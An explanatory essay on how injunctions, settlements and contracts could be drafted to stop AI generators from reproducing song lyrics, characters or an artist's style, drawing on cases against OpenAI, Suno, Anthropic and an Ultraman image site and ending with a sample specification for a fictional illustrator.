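An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d), every injunction from a US federal court must give its reasons, "state its terms specifically" and describe the acts it covers "in reasonable detail—and not by referring to the complaint or other document" (quoted in Eleventh Circuit, 2017). The Supreme Court explained in *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974) that the rule exists partly so that nobody is punished for disobeying an order too vague to understand.

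Judges take the rule seriously. The Fifth Circuit (2025) sided with a university that had challenged an injunction as too unspecific, and warned that the rule's demands "are no mere technical requirements". A Florida case concerned a single photograph, which is about as precise as a target can be. The two sides had agreed on a judgment that barred the defendant from "using the photograph identified in the Complaint". According to the order on Justia, the judge told them to rewrite it because the injunction itself has to describe what it forbids.

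In a dispute between two companies, Patriot and Sterling, Sterling accepted an injunction's ban on using files obtained from Patriot's computers. But it argued, according to FindLaw, that the rest of the injunction was so vague that it amounted to an order not to break the law. The Seventh Circuit agreed in 2008 and vacated the injunction.

An order saying "Do not generate pictures in Hollie Mengert's style" would very probably fail too. The phrase identifies no particular work, and Sobel and Mengert couldn't agree on whether existing pictures were in her style. The judge couldn't fix this by referring to the pictures in her complaint, and copying them into the order would still leave unclear how similar a new picture may be. "Do not infringe Mengert's copyrights" would only repeat the law. The rule requires only reasonable detail, so an order against close copies of particular pictures would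 have a much better chance, but it wouldn't protect her style.

### Nine songs in Munich

A German court used a list of works in a case about language models. GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), forbids OpenAI to reproduce any of the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in its language models or its chatbot's answers without GEMA's consent. For answers, the ban also covers altered versions. Each violation can cost OpenAI up to €250,000.

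The lyrics are in an annex to the order, so nobody can dispute which songs it covers. The terms "in part" and "altered" are much less definite, and the judges had to decide whether they could use them. They allowed the terms because GEMA had tied its request to chats in which the model had already produced the lyrics. They reasoned that listing every possible extract or alteration would be unmanageable, and that GEMA shouldn't have to sue again over each new one. They expected OpenAI to work out from the documented chats whether another answer fell under the ban. An American judge could use the same method but would have to put the examples in the order itself.

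The judges also said that an answer infringes if the lyric's creative elements are recognisable in it, and that the details matter rather than the overall impression. This test is close to the one Judge Wardlaw wanted in the tattoo case. The chatbot had altered all nine lyrics, some of them heavily, but reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" word for word.

GEMA's lawyers had got these answers by asking plain questions, such as what the words of a song were, with web search turned off. OpenAI replied that a user can provoke a model into producing almost any text. To demonstrate this, it gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an answer in this way, but they saw no resemblance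 between the puzzles and GEMA's questions. They were probably right, although some of GEMA's chats used a customised chatbot with instructions that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics.

OpenAI also asked for six months to comply. The judges refused because the company had known of the complaint for a year and, by its own account, could train a new model in six months. But the judgment notes that researchers have found no method that fully prevents such answers for every kind of prompt. The order allows no set rate of failure, and no developer can prove by testing that its model will never fail. German courts impose these fines only on a company that is at fault, so an isolated failure may not lead to one.

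The case is now before Munich's higher regional court, according to a law firm's summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each half of the ban if it provides €200,000 as security.

The same Munich court used the list method again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) covers five pieces of music and the chorus of a sixth, "Mambo No. 5", so a list can single out part of a work. It also bans copying them to train a model in the United States. The prompts used as evidence were less like ordinary use than those in the OpenAI case. GEMA's side pasted in each song's original words, title and musical style, entering the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". By its own account, it then chose the result that showed the infringement most strikingly. This proves that Suno could reproduce the songs,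 but not how often it did. GEMA answered that ordinary users paste in lyrics all the time.

A list is the most precise of these instruments and also the narrowest. The order against OpenAI covers nine songs from GEMA's repertoire, and adding a tenth would require a new agreement or lawsuit.

### Ordinary prompts in Guangzhou

The Guangzhou Internet Court defined success by what users could generate. In February 2024 it ruled on a suit by the Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, against the operator of a website that generated pictures of him. The judges refused to make the operator delete Ultraman from the training data, because it was using another firm's model and hadn't trained it. Instead they ordered the operator to filter keywords until users entering normal prompts about Ultraman could no longer get pictures substantially similar to the protected ones.

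This order requires suppression, which was within the operator's control. It is also better than an order to block the word "Ultraman", which the operator could obey while the site still drew him for users who typed the name of one of his versions, such as Tiga. Under this order, the operator has to keep adding keywords until the site stops producing pictures of him.

The order's weak point is the word "normal". A plain request for Ultraman is normal and OpenAI's 13 puzzles are not, but a request for a silver and red giant with glowing oval eyes is somewhere in between. Pasted lyrics raised the same difficulty in the Suno case. A court could settle much of this by requiring a random sample of real requests, since what users type is a fair measure of normal use. The order would still rely on substantial similarity, which jurors and judges apply very differently.

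### Guardrails and a list without an end

In October 2023 eight music publishers, including Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic over lyrics that its chatbot, Claude, had learned and could reproduce. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is going on, requiring Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to stop using the publishers' lyrics to train future models.

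The two sides settled the first part themselves. Judge Eumi Lee made their agreement an order in January 2025 by signing the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). Anthropic must keep its guardrails and apply them consistently to new models and products. It may change them as long as it doesn't "materially diminish the efficacy" of the guardrails. If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or state that it won't. The publishers can then go back to the judge.

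The standard is Anthropic's own earlier performance, so the two sides could agree on it without defining a forbidden output. But the document doesn't describe the guardrails or record how well they worked. Suppose they failed on 2 of 100 test prompts in January and on 5 of 100 in June. The difference could easily be chance. If they failed on 200 of 10,000 and then 500 of 10,000, chance couldn't explain the difference, but the two sides could still argue about whether three percentage points are "material". A baseline test in an annex would have prevented disputes about the earlier failure rate, though not about what counts as material.

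Judge Lee refused the other part of the request in March 2025. The publishers had listed 500 songs but conceded that these were only examples. In her ruling, quoted by Gizmodo, she wrote that their lawyer couldn't say how many songs the injunction would cover, and that it would extend to "an unknowable universe of songs" they might acquire later. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) says the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and that Anthropic had no clear way to find out which songs they were. The judge's main worry was the "seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the works (quoted in Sookman, 2025). She also found that the publishers hadn't shown irreparable harm, which an injunction of this kind requires (Reuters, *Anthropic wins early round in music publishers' AI copyright case*, 2025), so a complete list might not have been enough.

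The lawyer Su Li, in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, concludes that the obstacle to court-ordered unlearning is the lack of clear and manageable terms, not the technology. That seems half right. The publishers could have fixed the unclear terms with a database, because every song in their catalogues has a definite text. Considerable technical obstacles also remain even after someone has written a clear definition.

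The January agreement covers the same open-ended catalogue, since the publishers may complain about lyrics to any song they own or control. This causes less trouble because each complaint starts an investigation of particular outputs, so Anthropic can comply without first identifying the whole catalogue.

The publishers' current request is much better defined. In March 2026 they asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs, in training and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any outputs containing lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The Munich judges had rejected a very similar argument from OpenAI.

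The songs are settled, and the dispute is now about the outputs. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and wondered how to divide up the case (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The publishers also brought a second lawsuit over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed those claims in early November but allowed the publishers to try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

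### A standard of effort

European judges have also accepted that a company can comply without stopping every user from reaching the material. France's data protection authority had ordered Google to remove certain links from search results for people's names on every version of its search engine worldwide. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law required this only on the versions for EU countries. Google had to prevent users searching from those countries from reaching the links, or at least "seriously discourage" them from doing so.

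This standard is sensible where perfect prevention is impossible, as it is for image generators. A company can meet it even if the determined users whom the Munich judges set aside as provokers still succeed. But the ruling gives no number, so a regulator and a company could disagree about whether a filter that stops 90% of attempts discourages people seriously enough.

Google's task was also easier because the order concerned particular links that appear in a search for a particular name. The web pages stayed online, and users could still find them with other search terms. A developer who blocks prompts containing an artist's name gives similar protection, but a picture in the artist's style can do the same damage whether or not the user typed the name.

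### Matching a file instead of a face

The NO FAKES bill, which would let people control realistic digital replicas of their face and voice, uses digital fingerprints to deal with repeated uploads. The U.S. Senate's text defines a fingerprint as an identifier so specific to one piece of material that a false match with any other is effectively impossible. Its main example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one.

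Suppose a singer finds a fake video of herself on a video-sharing site and sends the site a valid notice. The site would have to remove that video and any later upload with a matching fingerprint. It wouldn't need to decide again whether the video is realistic or whether the singer is recognisable, because her notice has already identified the file. The matching duty doesn't cover copies uploaded before the site processed the notice, so she would have to report those separately.

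The duty doesn't cover new fakes either. If someone generates 1,000 different videos of the singer, each has its own fingerprint, and she needs a notice for each. If a site uses a strict hash, someone could also avoid a match by cropping the original video slightly. The bill lets sites choose other techniques, some of which recognise a video after cropping or compression, but these still detect only copies of the same video.

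A site could instead search for her face. That would find new fakes, but it would also find genuine interviews, lawful parodies and strangers who look like her, so it would fall far short of the bill's "effectively certain" standard. The drafters chose a rule that produces almost no false matches but leaves the singer to find each new fake herself. This is probably the right choice for a duty that applies automatically to millions of uploads, but it protects her only against particular files rather than protecting her likeness in general.

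### OpenAI's line between artists and studios

Companies can set rules on style before a court decides who owns a style. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, the company blocked requests for the style of an individual living artist but allowed the broader styles of studios. Users then turned their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro*. According to Authors Alliance's *Ghibli, Ghiblification, Copyright and Style*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million new users in one hour.

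The rule is easy to apply to a prompt, since a program can look up whether a name belongs to a living person. But it doesn't distinguish between the resulting pictures. Hayao Miyazaki had worked in animation for more than twenty years before Studio Ghibli was founded in 1985, and he brought his style with him. The rule would forbid a request that used his name, but a request that used the studio's name could produce much the same picture. The rule also stops protecting artists when they die, although copyright in their works usually lasts for decades longer.

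The nonprofit Authors Alliance opposes legal protection for style, partly because a studio could then stop a filmmaker from taking a style to a rival. A company rule avoids this danger because it limits only what one product generates, but artists can't enforce it. OpenAI decided what its rule covers and can change it without asking them.

### A specification for one illustrator

Suppose Nora Lind, a fictional children's illustrator, asks a developer to stop its image generator from imitating her. The developer runs the model on its own servers and is willing to sign an agreement, although copyright law probably wouldn't force it to. The table lists what the agreement could contain.

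| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Named works | 40 of her published illustrations, reproduced in the agreement |
| Pictures that count | 20 generated pictures that both sides accept as in her style, half of them showing subjects she has never drawn |
| Pictures that don't count | 20 generated pictures that both sides accept as outside it, including watercolours in the manner of Beatrix Potter and Lind's own subjects in other styles |
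| Borderline rule | Five illustrators and art buyers compare each test picture with the 40 works and answer "hers", "not hers" or "either is reasonable". Four answers of "hers" make a clear hit, four of "not hers" make a clean picture, and any other result is borderline |
| Named test | 1,000 pictures from a random sample of real requests that mention Lind or her books, one request per user |
| Description test | 1,000 pictures from descriptions of her style that don't name her, by illustrators who haven't tried the model |
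| Tolerated error | Named test: at most 4 clear hits, and at most 38 clear and borderline pictures together. Description test: at most 38 clear hits |
| Limit on damage | The model must still draw Potter-like watercolours at least 90% as often as before when users ask for them |
| Review | Every 12 months, and before the release of any new or retrained version |

The limits come from the error bounds for a finite sample. Four hits in 1,000 pictures put the 95% upper bound just under 1%, and 38 put it just under 5%. The developer has to aim well below 1% or 5%. A model whose true rate of imitating Lind in named requests is 0.5% is within the 1% limit, but it would fail 56% of tests by producing five or more clear hits.

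The description test is more lenient because Fuchi and Takagi found that erasure methods handle descriptions of a style much worse than names. The borderline limit is there to stop a developer from passing by turning obvious imitations into arguable ones. The test also takes little labour. At ten seconds a picture, each panel member needs about five and a half hours to judge all 2,000. The developer could use a classifier for daily monitoring, but the panel's votes decide whether the model passes.

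Lind would get a promise she can check, and the developer would know before each release what it has to achieve. Neither has to describe her style in words. Another panel might vote differently on some pictures, so both sides should approve the panel's members before anyone sees the results. A court could enforce the agreement fairly easily, since everything it needs is in the document.

The promise still allows a lot of imitation. If users name Lind in 100,000 requests a year, a model that only just met the limits could produce 1,000 clear imitations and another 4,000 arguable ones. She could lose a commission to some of those. The model would also still contain her style, because the agreement covers only what it draws. A user could upload her illustrations and ask for more like them, which neither test covers. Somebody could also train a different, downloadable model on her pictures, as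 Mengert's imitator did. If Lind starts working in ink next spring, the agreement won't cover her new style until the next review.
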